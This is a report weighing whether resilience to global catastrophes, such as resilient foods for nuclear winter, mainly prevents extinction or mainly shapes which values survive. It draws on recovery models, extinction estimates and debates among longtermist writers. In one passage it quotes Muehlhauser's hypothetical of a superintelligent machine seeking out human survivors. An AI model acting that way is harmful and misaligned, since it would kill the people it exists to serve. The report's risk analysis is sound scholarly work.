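# Does resilience to global catastrophes mainly prevent extinction or mainly improve the long-term future?

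## What resilience is and the two ways it could affect the long-term future

Resilience to global catastrophes is the capacity, prepared in advance, to meet people's basic needs and keep society working after a catastrophe. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or disrupts civilisation worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an extreme pandemic. Resilience most obviously benefits the people alive at the time. People disagree about whether it matters for the long-term future mainly because it keeps humanity from dying out or mainly because it changes what kind of civilisation carries on.

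### A war that blocks the sun

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could release enough smoke from burning cities to block sunlight for five to ten years, according to Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. In this nuclear winter, temperatures would drop and harvests would fail across much of the world. The world stores roughly half a year of food. By one estimate in the paper, five years without normal sunlight would kill about 90% of the people who survived the war itself. That estimate assumes no further fighting, no food aid and no migration, with trade continuing at a single world price. Aid would lower the figure and fighting would raise it, so it is a rough guide at best.

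Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive and would take too long to help if the war came soon. Buying the food quickly would also leave millions more people malnourished. The paper instead proposes resilient foods, which people can produce with little or no sunlight or with damaged agriculture. Mushrooms grow on wood and other plant matter. Bacteria can turn natural gas or hydrogen into edible protein, and factories can extract sugar from plant fibre. Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and simple greenhouses in the tropics could keep some ordinary crops growing. The paper estimates that these foods could technically provide several times the calories everyone would need, but no country has had to attempt the scale-up. David Denkenberger, the lead author, co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches these foods.

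Food production on this scale depends on working industry. Denkenberger and his co-authors expect most of the world's infrastructure to keep running under a darkened sky. But the war would still wreck industry in the countries it hit, and Denkenberger expects that loss to cascade through the global economy even if no nuclear winter followed. He made the point in August 2025, in the comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). As an example of a backup, Denkenberger gave vehicles that run on wood gas, a fuel made by heating wood with little air. These vehicles can also generate electricity.

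None of this would save anyone from the blasts, the fires or the early radiation, but it could determine whether the survivors have enough to eat. It could also affect later centuries in two different ways. Without it, mass starvation might lead to a permanent collapse or, conceivably, extinction. Or many people might survive and rebuild, but then live for generations under the governments that won the fights over food.

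### Prevention, containment and resilience

Resilience is what remains when better options have failed. Denkenberger has put the options in order as a series of fallback plans:

- **Plan A:** prevent catastrophes.
- **Plan B:** contain them, for example by keeping a nuclear war from escalating or by suppressing an extreme pandemic.
- **Plan C:** keep civilisation going although the catastrophe has become very bad.
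- **Plan D:** recover from the collapse of civilisation.
- **Plan E:** maintain a refuge in case everyone else dies.
- **Plan F:** resurrect civilisation.

Plan C includes resilient foods, wood-gas generators, and preparations for a pandemic so frightening that workers stay at home and the electricity and water systems begin to fail. Denkenberger's suggestions for a pandemic include ultraviolet light to disinfect air, filters, better ventilation, temporary housing for workers, and backup ways to supply heat, food and water. A refuge, such as a stocked bunker cut off from the outside world, is plan E.

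A single measure can serve more than one plan. For example, air filters help with containment by slowing an infection's spread, and they help with resilience by making it safer for engineers to work at power stations.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the same defences into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response, which is roughly containment, lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global one. Resilience lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe eventually causes human extinction. This third layer covers plans C, D and E, since it includes isolated communities, people with years of stored food, and a few survivors who manage to rebuild.

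But this definition also settles the question in advance. If resilience is whatever stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, its long-term value must lie in preventing extinction. That is reasonable in a paper about extinction risk that explicitly sets other existential risks aside. Comparing the two possible benefits requires a definition that leaves the outcome open, which is the reason to define resilience by basic needs and a working society.

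### Extinction, collapse, recovery and lock-in

Extinction means that no humans are left. A catastrophe is sub-extinction when some people survive it, however few.

Collapse is the loss of central government, long-distance trade and industry across most of the world. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a similar definition that also includes widespread conflict and a focus on the short term. Plenty of global catastrophes would stop well short of this. Their paper sorts food shocks by the fall in world agricultural output. The food system usually absorbs a fall of up to 3%. A fall of between 3% and 30% would be worse than anything in the past half century and would probably do harm worldwide, and one above 30% could plausibly bring civilisation down. (The upper boundary is the geometric mean of a 10% and a 100% loss, about 32%, rounded.)

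A catastrophe in the middle band, such as a new crop disease or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, might cut food output by about 10%. The world could in principle cover that gap by wasting less food and using fewer crops for animal feed and biofuel. Food prices could still rise beyond what poor people can pay, and one study that the paper cites estimates 500 million expected deaths. Almost nobody would expect such a shock to cause human extinction, but it could easily change how countries treat one another.

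Recovery is the return of industrial technology after a collapse. Values are the moral attitudes and political institutions, such as tolerance, trust and democracy, that guide a society's large decisions. A society could recover its steel mills and power grid without regaining any of these values.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Lock-in is the point at which a set of values or a distribution of power becomes effectively permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, or AGI) as one likely moment of lock-in. It also gives the example of a permanent world government. Lock-in matters here because a change in values that wears off after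 a century or two would have little effect on the long-term future.

### Surviving and Flourishing

There is a compact way to write down the two kinds of benefit. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, splits the value of the long-term future into two factors. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. The value of the future is the first multiplied by the second:

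V = S × F

The derivation is in a supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). It starts from a scale on which the extinction of all Earth-originating life has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of what one thinks could happen. The expected value of the future is then a sum over the two cases:

V = P(survive) × E(value if survive) + P(not survive) × E(value if not survive)

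The value in the second case is zero by definition, so the second term disappears. The first term still includes the chance of surviving later centuries as well as this one. Forethought assumes that nothing done today can change the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance multiplies the value of every option by the same constant. Dropping the constant doesn't change how the options rank, which leaves V = S × F. If S were 0.9 and F were 0.5, V would be 0.45.

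The assumption about later centuries is doubtful for resilience. Denkenberger and colleagues include among their list of harms that the trauma of one catastrophe makes later ones more likely. They also list the possibility that a collapsed civilisation never recovers and is eventually destroyed by a natural disaster, which could take far longer than a century. In both cases, a war this century would change the odds of surviving later centuries, and a full account of resilience would have to include those odds in the formula.

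Forethought counts a future as a failure of Surviving (S) if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, because hardly any disaster would lead to a future of exactly zero value. This band is so narrow that a world that achieved only 1% of the value of the best feasible future would count as having survived, but with a very low F.

### Where permanent totalitarianism belongs

Under global totalitarianism, one regime rules the whole world, controls all of life and has no outside rival. Sources disagree about whether permanent global totalitarianism would be a failure to survive or a failure to flourish, so some of the dispute over resilience is about how to classify outcomes.

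The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, the term covers any outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The entry's examples include human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism. *Beyond Existential Risk* also counts a totalitarian regime that the world never escapes as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives.

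Denkenberger accepts that global totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe, but he counts reducing its likelihood as increasing flourishing rather than preventing extinction. In his 2025 comment he wrote that the largest long-term advantage of resilience is "not preventing extinction, but instead increasing flourishing". His first example was a lower chance of "other existential catastrophes like global totalitarianism".

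That example may be misclassified under MacAskill's definitions. He uses "not-Surviving" to mean anything in the near term that locks humanity into a future of almost no value. That includes extinction, a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves humans alive, and a totalitarian regime that destroys nearly everything worthwhile. Preventing such a regime would therefore raise S, and F would describe only the futures that avoided all of these outcomes.

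Whether a permanent world dictatorship lowers S or F depends on the regime, though. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that such a dictatorship could have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. Given Forethought's narrow band around zero, a dictatorship that left 5% of the best feasible value would lower F, while one that left almost nothing would lower S. One that filled the world with suffering would have a value far below the band, so it would also lower F. MacAskill does place risks of astronomical suffering under Flourishing.

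Existential catastrophe might be hard to define even with more careful wording. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and surveys several definitions that could each be useful. One choice is whether to measure a catastrophe by the loss of expected value or by the loss of potential. Under a regime that will very probably last for ever but that a revolt could in principle overthrow, the expected value of the future has fallen sharply, but much of its potential is arguably intact.

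Two people could agree on every fact about what happens after a nuclear war and still disagree about what resilience "mainly" does. If its largest effect were to make permanent totalitarianism less likely, it would be correct to say either that resilience mainly prevents existential catastrophe or that it mainly improves flourishing.

The rest of this report sorts outcomes by what happens to people and their civilisation, regardless of how good or bad those outcomes are. Extinction and permanent collapse form one category. The other covers every change in the values of a surviving or recovered civilisation, including permanent global totalitarianism and advanced AI built with worse values.

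| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Factor it lowers in S × F | Side under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | S | Extinction |
| Collapse with no recovery | Yes | S | Extinction |
| Permanent totalitarianism, almost no value left | Yes | S | Values |
| Permanent totalitarianism, 5% of best feasible value left | Yes, if that loss is drastic | F | Values |
| Permanent totalitarianism, far worse than nothing | Yes | F | Values |
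| Recovery with somewhat less tolerance or democracy | No | F | Values |

The third row is where the convention and the formula come apart. Write *e* for the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, and *t* for the chance that a surviving civilisation gets locked into a future of almost no value. Then S = 1 − *e* − *t*, and

V = (1 − *e* − *t*) × F

The extinction side of the question is how far resilience lowers *e*, and the values side is how far it lowers *t* and raises F. Separating the two is useful because they require different evidence. Estimating *e* takes facts about food, population and the rebuilding of industry, whereas *t* and F depend on who holds power after a catastrophe and how they got it.

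A few cases are hard to classify. Denkenberger and colleagues mention a lasting loss of trust as one thing that might keep civilisation from recovering. If it did, the permanent collapse would count on the extinction side, even though a change in values caused it. If industry recovered anyway but people remained less trusting, the same loss of trust would count on the values side.

There are three views on how to weigh the two effects. The first is that the long-term value of resilience lies in preventing extinction or permanent collapse. The second, which Denkenberger has held since about 2018, is that it lies mainly in which values and institutions survive, because a damaged world might fall under global totalitarianism or pass worse values on to advanced AI. The third is that nobody knows whether values after a catastrophe would be better or worse than today's.

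## The case that resilience matters because it prevents extinction or permanent collapse

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk, describes the smaller war in its retelling as a tragedy in which billions die, nations fall and recovery takes centuries. It describes the larger war as many times worse, because that war also rules out every later human life. Parfit held that the gap between 99% and 100% was "very much greater" than the gap between no deaths and 99%. The online essayist Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, quotes that phrase to argue against the priorities people have drawn from it.

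The comparison doesn't mention resilience. Getting from one to the other takes a few steps:

1. Nearly all the value at stake in a global catastrophe lies in the generations who could live afterwards.
2. If anyone survives, people will eventually rebuild, and their long-term prospects will be about as good as ours are now.
3. So a sub-extinction catastrophe, however terrible for the people in it, does little harm to the long-term future.
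4. So resilience has long-term value only where it stops extinction, or stops a collapse from which nobody would recover.

Most of the dispute is about step 2, the recovery premise. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, point out that giving priority to extinction could make sense if only extinction could change humanity's long-term path. If lesser catastrophes can also end advanced civilisation for good, they deserve priority too. Baum and colleagues find supporters of each position, with Parfit and Carl Sagan among those who put extinction first, but very little careful study of which position the facts support.

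It helps to split up *e*, the chance of extinction or permanent collapse:

*e* = *x* + *c* × (1 − *q*)

Here *x* is the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, either at once or within a few decades, *c* is the chance that it causes a collapse with survivors, and *q* is the chance that the survivors' descendants recover. Resilience could lower *x* by keeping more people alive, lower *c* by keeping society running, or raise *q* by preserving what later generations need to rebuild. If the recovery premise is true, *q* is close to 1, so the last term nearly disappears and only *x* matters.

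### Bunkers and neglected worst cases

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI may be the most urgent existential risk. For nuclear wars, supervolcanoes and most other catastrophes, he wrote, "we are already set up for a species-preserving number of humans to survive", for instance in bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. A superintelligent machine, unlike a volcano, could seek out the survivors. Nick Beckstead quoted the passage in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a GiveWell post explaining why its grant-making programme did not concentrate on extinction alone.

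Muehlhauser's argument is a problem for this case for resilience. If enough people would survive without extra resilience, *x* is already tiny for the catastrophes that resilience handles well. Stored food would also not help much against a machine that was hunting down survivors.

Beckstead himself rejected the recovery premise, mainly for lack of evidence, though he still thought full recovery significantly more likely than not. By the estimates he cited, the world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed at most about 5% of the world's people. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so nobody has seen what such a loss would do to a modern society. He also described ways the harm could last, from stalled science to authoritarian rule. Since sub-extinction catastrophes are much more likely than extinction, even a small chance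 of not recovering from them would matter. If they were 20 times as likely, and one in 20 ended without recovery, failure to recover would be as likely as extinction. Beckstead guessed that the two dangers were roughly comparable for every source of risk except AI.

Carl Shulman, who had reviewed a draft, agreed about the totals in a comment on the post that August, but pointed out that they might not show where extra effort would do the most good. Governments and universities don't give the worst cases as much more attention as their long-run importance would justify, and he noted that nuclear winter had almost no scientific literature. An extra researcher might therefore achieve more by working on the cases that could cause extinction.

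Beckstead replied that the less extreme versions of most risks were about as neglected as the extreme ones. He thought Shulman's point applied most strongly to disaster shelters, which might allow humanity to recover from something that would otherwise kill everyone. But his earlier work on shelters had concluded that more effort could raise the chance of recovery only a little. Shulman accepted this and added that shelters already receive plenty of money for other reasons.

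Shelters are the clearest example of resilience that matters because it prevents extinction, since almost all of their long-term benefit comes in cases where everyone outside dies. If a catastrophe kills 99.9% of people, about 8 million remain, and a bunker adds only a few hundred more. Shelters are worth building for this purpose only if a catastrophe could plausibly kill everyone outside and the people inside could later come out and rebuild.

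### How many deaths would lead to extinction

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) worked through three scenarios, assuming in each that government, industrial farming, power and water had all failed.

| Killed by the initial catastrophe | Other damage | Initial survivors | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
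| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | Major infrastructure damage and nuclear winter | 800 million | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | Extensive infrastructure damage, severe nuclear winter, biological weapons | 800,000 | "Fairly unlikely" |

In the mildest scenario, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the food and fuel left in shops and depots would support billions of people for only several months to a year. She expects many to die in fights over these supplies, until the survivors were few enough to live on what remained. The remaining supplies might then last them up to a decade or possibly longer, which would give people time to learn to farm and fish. Some survivors would already know how to farm, since between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of them still had land and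 seed, that would be more than 50 million people.

Resilient foods are meant mainly for nuclear winter. In the models Rodriguez cites, the Northern Hemisphere cools by 10 to 30°C but the Southern by only 5 to 10°C, so some farming could probably continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in South America and Central Africa. Her best guess is that the population would fall to somewhere between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions, but not much lower. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that 90% of the war's survivors would die, which is a less severe outcome because it would leave several hundred million people alive. Denkenberger, the best-known advocate of resilient foods, was also among the experts who told Rodriguez that they didn't expect humanity to fall below a viable population even in fairly extreme sun-blocking scenarios. He therefore does not think that humanity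 needs resilient foods to avoid extinction in the near term.

Rodriguez estimates that the minimum viable population is only 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Falling below that would raise the risk of genetic disease but wouldn't make extinction certain. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, a death rate of at least 99.999%.

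The main support for her optimism is a simple calculation. If the survivors live in *n* separate groups and each group has a chance *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *pⁿ*. Take 8 million survivors and a very gloomy 99% chance that any given group fails:

- 800 groups of 10,000 people would all fail about 1 time in 3,000.
- 80 groups of 100,000 people would all fail 45% of the time.
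- 8 groups of a million people would all fail 92% of the time.

The last two figures look alarming, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of a million people would have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors.

The weak point is the assumption that the groups succeed or fail independently. She acknowledges this and says that any correlation makes the true risk higher. If there were a 5% chance of something that doomed every group at once, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, even with a million groups. Local droughts and poisoned wells would affect groups almost independently. A loss of sunlight would be a partly shared threat, though much milder in some places than in others. A pathogen that people carry from one group to the next might affect almost all of them.

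Geography does make the familiar stories of extinction after a nuclear war less plausible. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), Rodriguez considers two of them. In one, nobody works out how to produce food during ten years of cold. In the other, people fight over supplies for so long that they never restart farming. Either could easily happen in some regions, but for extinction it would have to happen to every group in the world, including people in New Zealand with access to fish, seaweed and potatoes. 80,000 Hours says about 300 people would be enough to rebuild the species.

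Radioactive fallout has the same limitation. Rodriguez cites a 1980s study that estimated 10,000 megatons of nuclear explosions would leave lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatons, so simple scaling gives 7.5%. Meltdowns at abandoned reactors could add to this, but Australia has only one reactor and nearly 3 million square miles of land.

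Survivors of a catastrophe might die because they lack survival skills, as some past explorers did. Members of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, died where the Inuit had lived well for millennia, because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted. Other European expeditions perished in Florida and Australia, where food was much easier to find. Rodriguez looked up the missing techniques in a popular survival handbook and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. Access to such handbooks makes ignorance less of a threat, although people would still have to practise the techniques while hungry and cold.

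Her evidence is thin in places, as she acknowledges. She reports spending five to ten hours on surviving without key systems, two or three on radiation, and one or two on conflict, so her "very unlikely" is only a rough estimate. But her conclusion about nuclear winter has some room for error. Even the lowest number of survivors she expects is in the hundreds of thousands, and she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

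### Forecasts for different catastrophes

Published forecasts follow the same pattern, at least for nuclear war. Arepo cites Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century is about 1 in 1,000. Arepo also cites estimates collected by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that put the chance of nuclear war at between 0.02% and 0.38% a year, or between 2% and 32% over a century. If these figures are all about right, roughly between 1 in 20 and 1 in 300 nuclear wars would cause an existential catastrophe. This is only a rough cross-check, because the estimates come from different people using different definitions.

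Estimates for all risks combined are much higher. According to *High risk, low reward*, participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, and Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 6. But most of Ord's total comes from unaligned AI, which he puts at 1 in 10. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30, more than 30 times his figure for nuclear war.

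Of the catastrophes that resilience addresses, an extreme pandemic is the most likely to kill the last few thousand people, because a pathogen designed to kill can spread between groups that would otherwise be independent. If the aim is to prevent extinction, there is therefore a stronger case for isolated communities, air filters and protection for essential workers than for seaweed farms. Resilient foods could save billions of lives in a nuclear winter and still reduce *x* very little.

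### Whether survivors would rebuild

If *x* is small, much of the case depends on *q*, the chance of recovery. Rodriguez wrote a draft about this in 2019 and 2020 and published it in 2022, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong.

She started from a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants lose farming as well as industry. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period, so she expects people would invent it again if the climate allowed. A second industrialisation is harder to predict because the first began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread through trade so quickly that other countries had little chance to industrialise independently. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain's combination of cheap coal, high wages and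 scientific culture was rare. Beckstead heard the same disagreement when he consulted historians for the GiveWell post. David Christian thought some very general features of industrialisation were essentially inevitable, while Joel Mokyr argued that without Europe's scientific culture, nobody would ever have developed antibiotics or digital computers.

Rodriguez estimated the wait for an industrial revolution by treating it as a random event. If it had a 50% chance of arriving as early as it did, she estimates that the average wait after the start of farming would be about 10,000 years. If the chance was only 10%, the average wait would be about 90,000 years. She expects people rebuilding after a collapse to be faster because they would have books and machines to copy. Her best guess is that they would take between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is between 1,000 and 33,000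 years.

She estimates the odds of recovery by comparing those times with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe people out. She puts that rate at 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural threats. At that rate, the risk of extinction is about 0.01% over 100 years and nearly 4% over 33,000 years. She gives the chance of recovery as between 97% and 99.99%. Even if recovery took the 90,000-year average, which assumes no help from books or scrap metal, people would have about a 91% chance of rebuilding industry before going extinct.

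These percentages look more reassuring than they should. The calculation assumes that people will rebuild industry if they survive long enough, and estimates only whether they will survive that long, so it isn't evidence against a permanent obstacle to rebuilding. It also applies an extinction rate based on a long record of natural hazards to a small population that may have inherited a ruined climate and some surviving weapons. By the time she published, Rodriguez had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason was that extreme warming might keep temperatures high for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

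### Fuel and lost know-how

The obstacle most often proposed as permanent is a lack of easily accessible fossil fuels. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Civilisational Resilience* warns that people won't be able to collect coal from the surface a second time. Rodriguez argues that this wouldn't stop them from rebuilding. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States is a surface mine that people could work without advanced technology. In 2018 it produced about 100 million tons of coal, roughly twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could also replace some coal in places with enough forest. But the mine would mainly help people who live near it or can transport its coal, and later generations may have less coal left to mine.

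MacAskill's estimates suggest that using up the easily accessible fossil fuels would at least double the chance of failing to recover, from no more than 5% to over 10%. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, which Arepo quotes, he puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and at less than 90% if we have used up those fuels.

Knowledge may be easier to lose than coal. Nell Watson argues in *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* that a step down in technology could become permanent, because much of what people know is in their memories or on media that nobody could read afterwards. Watson thinks this is more likely than existential catastrophe, and recommends storing documentation from several generations of technology. Societies have lost important skills before. Islanders in one part of Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and became stuck on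 their island. Rodriguez points out that Europeans mostly lost the ability to make Roman concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing.

She answers that neither society had printed books in large numbers. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which 900,000 are in countries without nuclear weapons. Around 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably miss, and paper there could last for centuries. Knowledge of germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry would probably survive in print. The practical skill of a surgeon or an experimental scientist is harder to learn from a book, so survivors might keep the knowledge they need to grow food but lose some of what they need for modern industry.

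### Repeated collapse

Recovering industry would also mean recovering the ability to destroy it again. This is the part of the problem that Arepo thinks longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, have mostly missed. Most studies stop at the chance of recovery. Arepo multiplies it by another number, the chance of eventually succeeding once civilisation has recovered. Success here means settling other star systems for much of the time that the universe remains habitable. (Arepo calls this "flourishing", which is different from MacAskill's factor F. The essay deliberately leaves out how good future lives would be.)

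The essay simplifies an earlier model by the same writer. In that model, a civilisation is in one of seven states: extinct, struggling to survive, preindustrial, industrial, in a "time of perils", living on several planets, or living around several stars. The time of perils starts when people can build weapons that could bring down their own civilisation, and it ends when they have self-sustaining settlements on more than one planet. A civilisation has some probability of moving from one state to another. For example, a nuclear war might send people from the time of perils back to preindustrial life, and their descendants might advance again.

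The simplest version keeps these probabilities the same however often civilisation collapses. Let *s* be the chance that a civilisation in its time of perils reaches the stars without collapsing, *c* the chance that it collapses with survivors, and *q* the chance that those survivors get back to a time of perils. The overall chance of success, *P*, is then

*P* = *s* + *c* × *q* × *P*

A collapse immediately reduces humanity's chance of success from *P* to *q* × *P*, a proportional loss of 1 − *q*, whatever *s* and *c* are. If *q* is 97%, Rodriguez's lowest figure, a collapse does 3% of the long-term harm of extinction. This model formalizes the recovery premise, and on these assumptions Parfit was clearly right about the two wars.

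But the probabilities may get worse each time. Each civilisation uses up the fuel and ores that are easiest to reach, so the next one has to work harder to get them. Arepo represents this with a multiplier that makes each time of perils longer than the one before. If the annual risk of collapse is *r* and the dangerous period has *N* years left, the chance of getting through is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which falls as *N* grows. Our civilisation has already got through 80 years of its time of perils, which began in 1945, whereas a rebuilt civilisation would start from the beginning.

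| Annual risk and original length of the time of perils | Chance of success now | Next civilisation, 1.4 times as long | Next civilisation, 4 times as long | Next civilisation, 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 120 years | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3%, 155 years | 80% | 52% | 16% | About 0 |
| 1.6%, 360 years | 1.1% | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

All the figures for the next civilisation assume that it has already recovered. In the middle row, where the annual risk is 0.3%, losing our 80-year head start would lower the chance of success from 80% to about 63% even without any scarcity, with a new time of perils of the same 155 years. If that period became 1.4 times as long, a collapse followed by a full recovery would do 35% as much harm as extinction. If it became four times as long, the collapse would do 80% as much.

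Arepo offers these figures as illustrations. The two lower risks come from adding up published forecasts, and the highest comes from a quick calculation based on Cold War near misses. The multiplier is much less certain, and Arepo thinks it is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. So the table shows how doubts about resources could overturn Parfit's comparison, but it isn't evidence that they do.

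The essay compares resources to apples on a very tall tree. Each civilisation picks the lowest ones, so the next needs longer ladders. Michael Dickens objected in the comments that the ladders would be harder to rebuild, but that once people had rebuilt them, they could reach the apples again. Scarcity might then delay the return of industry without lengthening the dangerous period that follows. Arepo conceded that the parable had this problem, but maintained that progress after recovery could be slower too. Dickens also thought that, with realistic numbers, extinction risk would still be the more important of the two.

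Another objection is that survivors could reuse our scrap. Rodriguez and Shulman both suggest that abandoned buildings and vehicles might make rebuilding at least as easy as building was the first time. Arepo replies that much refined metal would corrode away within perhaps 500 years, and that some of the rest would be lost each time it was recycled. Plenty of scrap would remain if recovery took 100 years, at the fast end of Rodriguez's range, but if it took 3,700 years there would be very little, and none would be left for any civilisation after that.

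### What a dangerous future does to the argument

The more that people worry about repeated collapse, the less they can assume about step 1, the claim that nearly all the value lies in later generations. *High risk, low reward* uses a model by Ord to show why. Suppose that each century of human life has value *v*, and that each century has the same chance *R* of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then

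*v* × (1 − *R*) / *R*

The expected value of the future is equal to only four centuries like ours if the risk is 20% in every century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. In either case, eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, because later centuries would still carry the same risk.

When the risk per century is high, Parfit's two wars also differ less in how much value they destroy. Suppose that recovery from the 99% war took three centuries, and that those centuries counted for nothing. At 20% risk per century, humanity would have only about a 51% chance of surviving them, so the 99% war would destroy nearly half of the expected value of the future. At 0.1% risk per century, it would destroy about 0.3%.

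The claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important therefore holds only if the danger is temporary. Arepo's model assumes this, because in it a civilisation that has spread to other stars is safe from collapse. According to *High risk, low reward*, the claim that risk will soon fall to a low level is poorly supported. If that claim is wrong, preventing extinction is still worth a great deal to the people of the next few centuries, but it no longer outweighs everything else.

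### How the case depends on the odds of recovery

This evidence puts defenders of the extinction view in a difficult position. Evidence that humanity is hard to wipe out and good at rebuilding supports Parfit's comparison, but it removes most of the long-term benefit that resilience could have on their view. If recovery might fail, resilience has a larger potential benefit, but the claim that only extinction matters is weaker.

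Suppose, for illustration, that a collapse with survivors has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that better preparation would halve that chance. If survivors recover 99% of the time, preparation lowers *e* by 0.05 percentage points. If they recover 90% of the time, it lowers *e* by 0.5 points, ten times as much. Rodriguez's range and MacAskill's figure for a world without easy fossil fuels are about as far apart as these two recovery rates, so the size of the benefit depends largely on whether recovery is nearly certain or only very likely.

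The odds of recovery also affect what to prepare. If *q* is near 99%, the long-term case is strongest for measures that protect the last few thousand people, such as refuges and isolated communities that could wait out an engineered pandemic. If *q* is near 90%, keeping farms, factories and power stations working after a nuclear war also becomes a way to protect the distant future, because it prevents collapse. Technical libraries and unmined coal would also become more valuable, and the coal could matter to every later attempt if civilisation might have to rebuild several times.

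## The case that resilience mainly protects which values survive

David Denkenberger thinks the largest long-term benefit of resilience is a better future for a civilisation that survives. He could be right even if extinction were impossible. His view is therefore compatible with the possibility that humanity would survive and rebuild after almost any catastrophe, in which case resilience would add little by preventing extinction.

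In his August 2025 comment on MacAskill's essay, Denkenberger gave two examples, a lower chance of global totalitarianism and a better chance that "better values end up in AI". Neither has to involve a collapse. He explained elsewhere that he was thinking of a catastrophe that pushes a still-functioning world towards totalitarianism, and noted that some people think the Second World War could have ended that way.

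His argument needs four premises:

1. Catastrophes that some people survive are far more likely than extinction.
2. Such a catastrophe would leave the survivors with worse values than they would otherwise have had.
3. Resilience would prevent part of that worsening.
4. Some of what it prevents would otherwise last until values were locked in.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. In a 2015 GiveWell post, Nick Beckstead said he believed that even most people who want to focus on extinction would accept it, with advanced AI as a possible exception. Premise 4 is less demanding than it sounds. If people built AGI 20 years after a nuclear war, and AGI locked in its builders' values, the worsening would need to last only 20 years.

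These premises imply that resilience has this long-term benefit, but not that it is the largest one. It would also have to exceed the benefit of preventing extinction and permanent collapse, which may not be hard. In the earlier illustration, collapse had a 10% chance, survivors recovered 99% of the time, and preparation lowered *e*, the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, by 0.05 percentage points. If there is also a 10% chance of a catastrophe that damages values, preparation would match that benefit by making the average future after such a catastrophe only 0.5% better.

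### Three catastrophes

MacAskill replied that he agreed about preventing catastrophes, but wanted to "see the argument spelled out a bit more" for resilience. Denkenberger answered with three scenarios.

A nuclear war could destroy a great deal of industry without causing a nuclear winter. Crops could still grow, but farmers might have no fuel or fertiliser, and the shortages would spread to countries that were not bombed. Denkenberger argues that wood-gas vehicles would greatly speed up recovery and reduce deaths. He then reasons that if fewer people killed each other over scarce resources, their values would be better, which would make global totalitarianism and AI with bad values less likely. Resilience would make the shortage shorter and less severe, but the ruined cities and the hatred left by the war would remain.

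If the war does cause a nuclear winter, Denkenberger expects countries to ban trade and fight over the remaining food. He thinks they would be more likely to cooperate if they realised that cooperation could feed everyone. Cooperation therefore depends partly on what governments believe.

Suppose two countries each need 10 units of food a year and can grow only 12 between them. However they divide it, at least one will go hungry, so each has a reason to seize what it can. Suppose also that one has the wood and gas for making resilient foods and the other has the factories. Alone, each can produce 7 units, but if they trade they can produce 22 between them. Either country might still get enough food by winning a war, but it would also get enough by trading, without the risk of losing.

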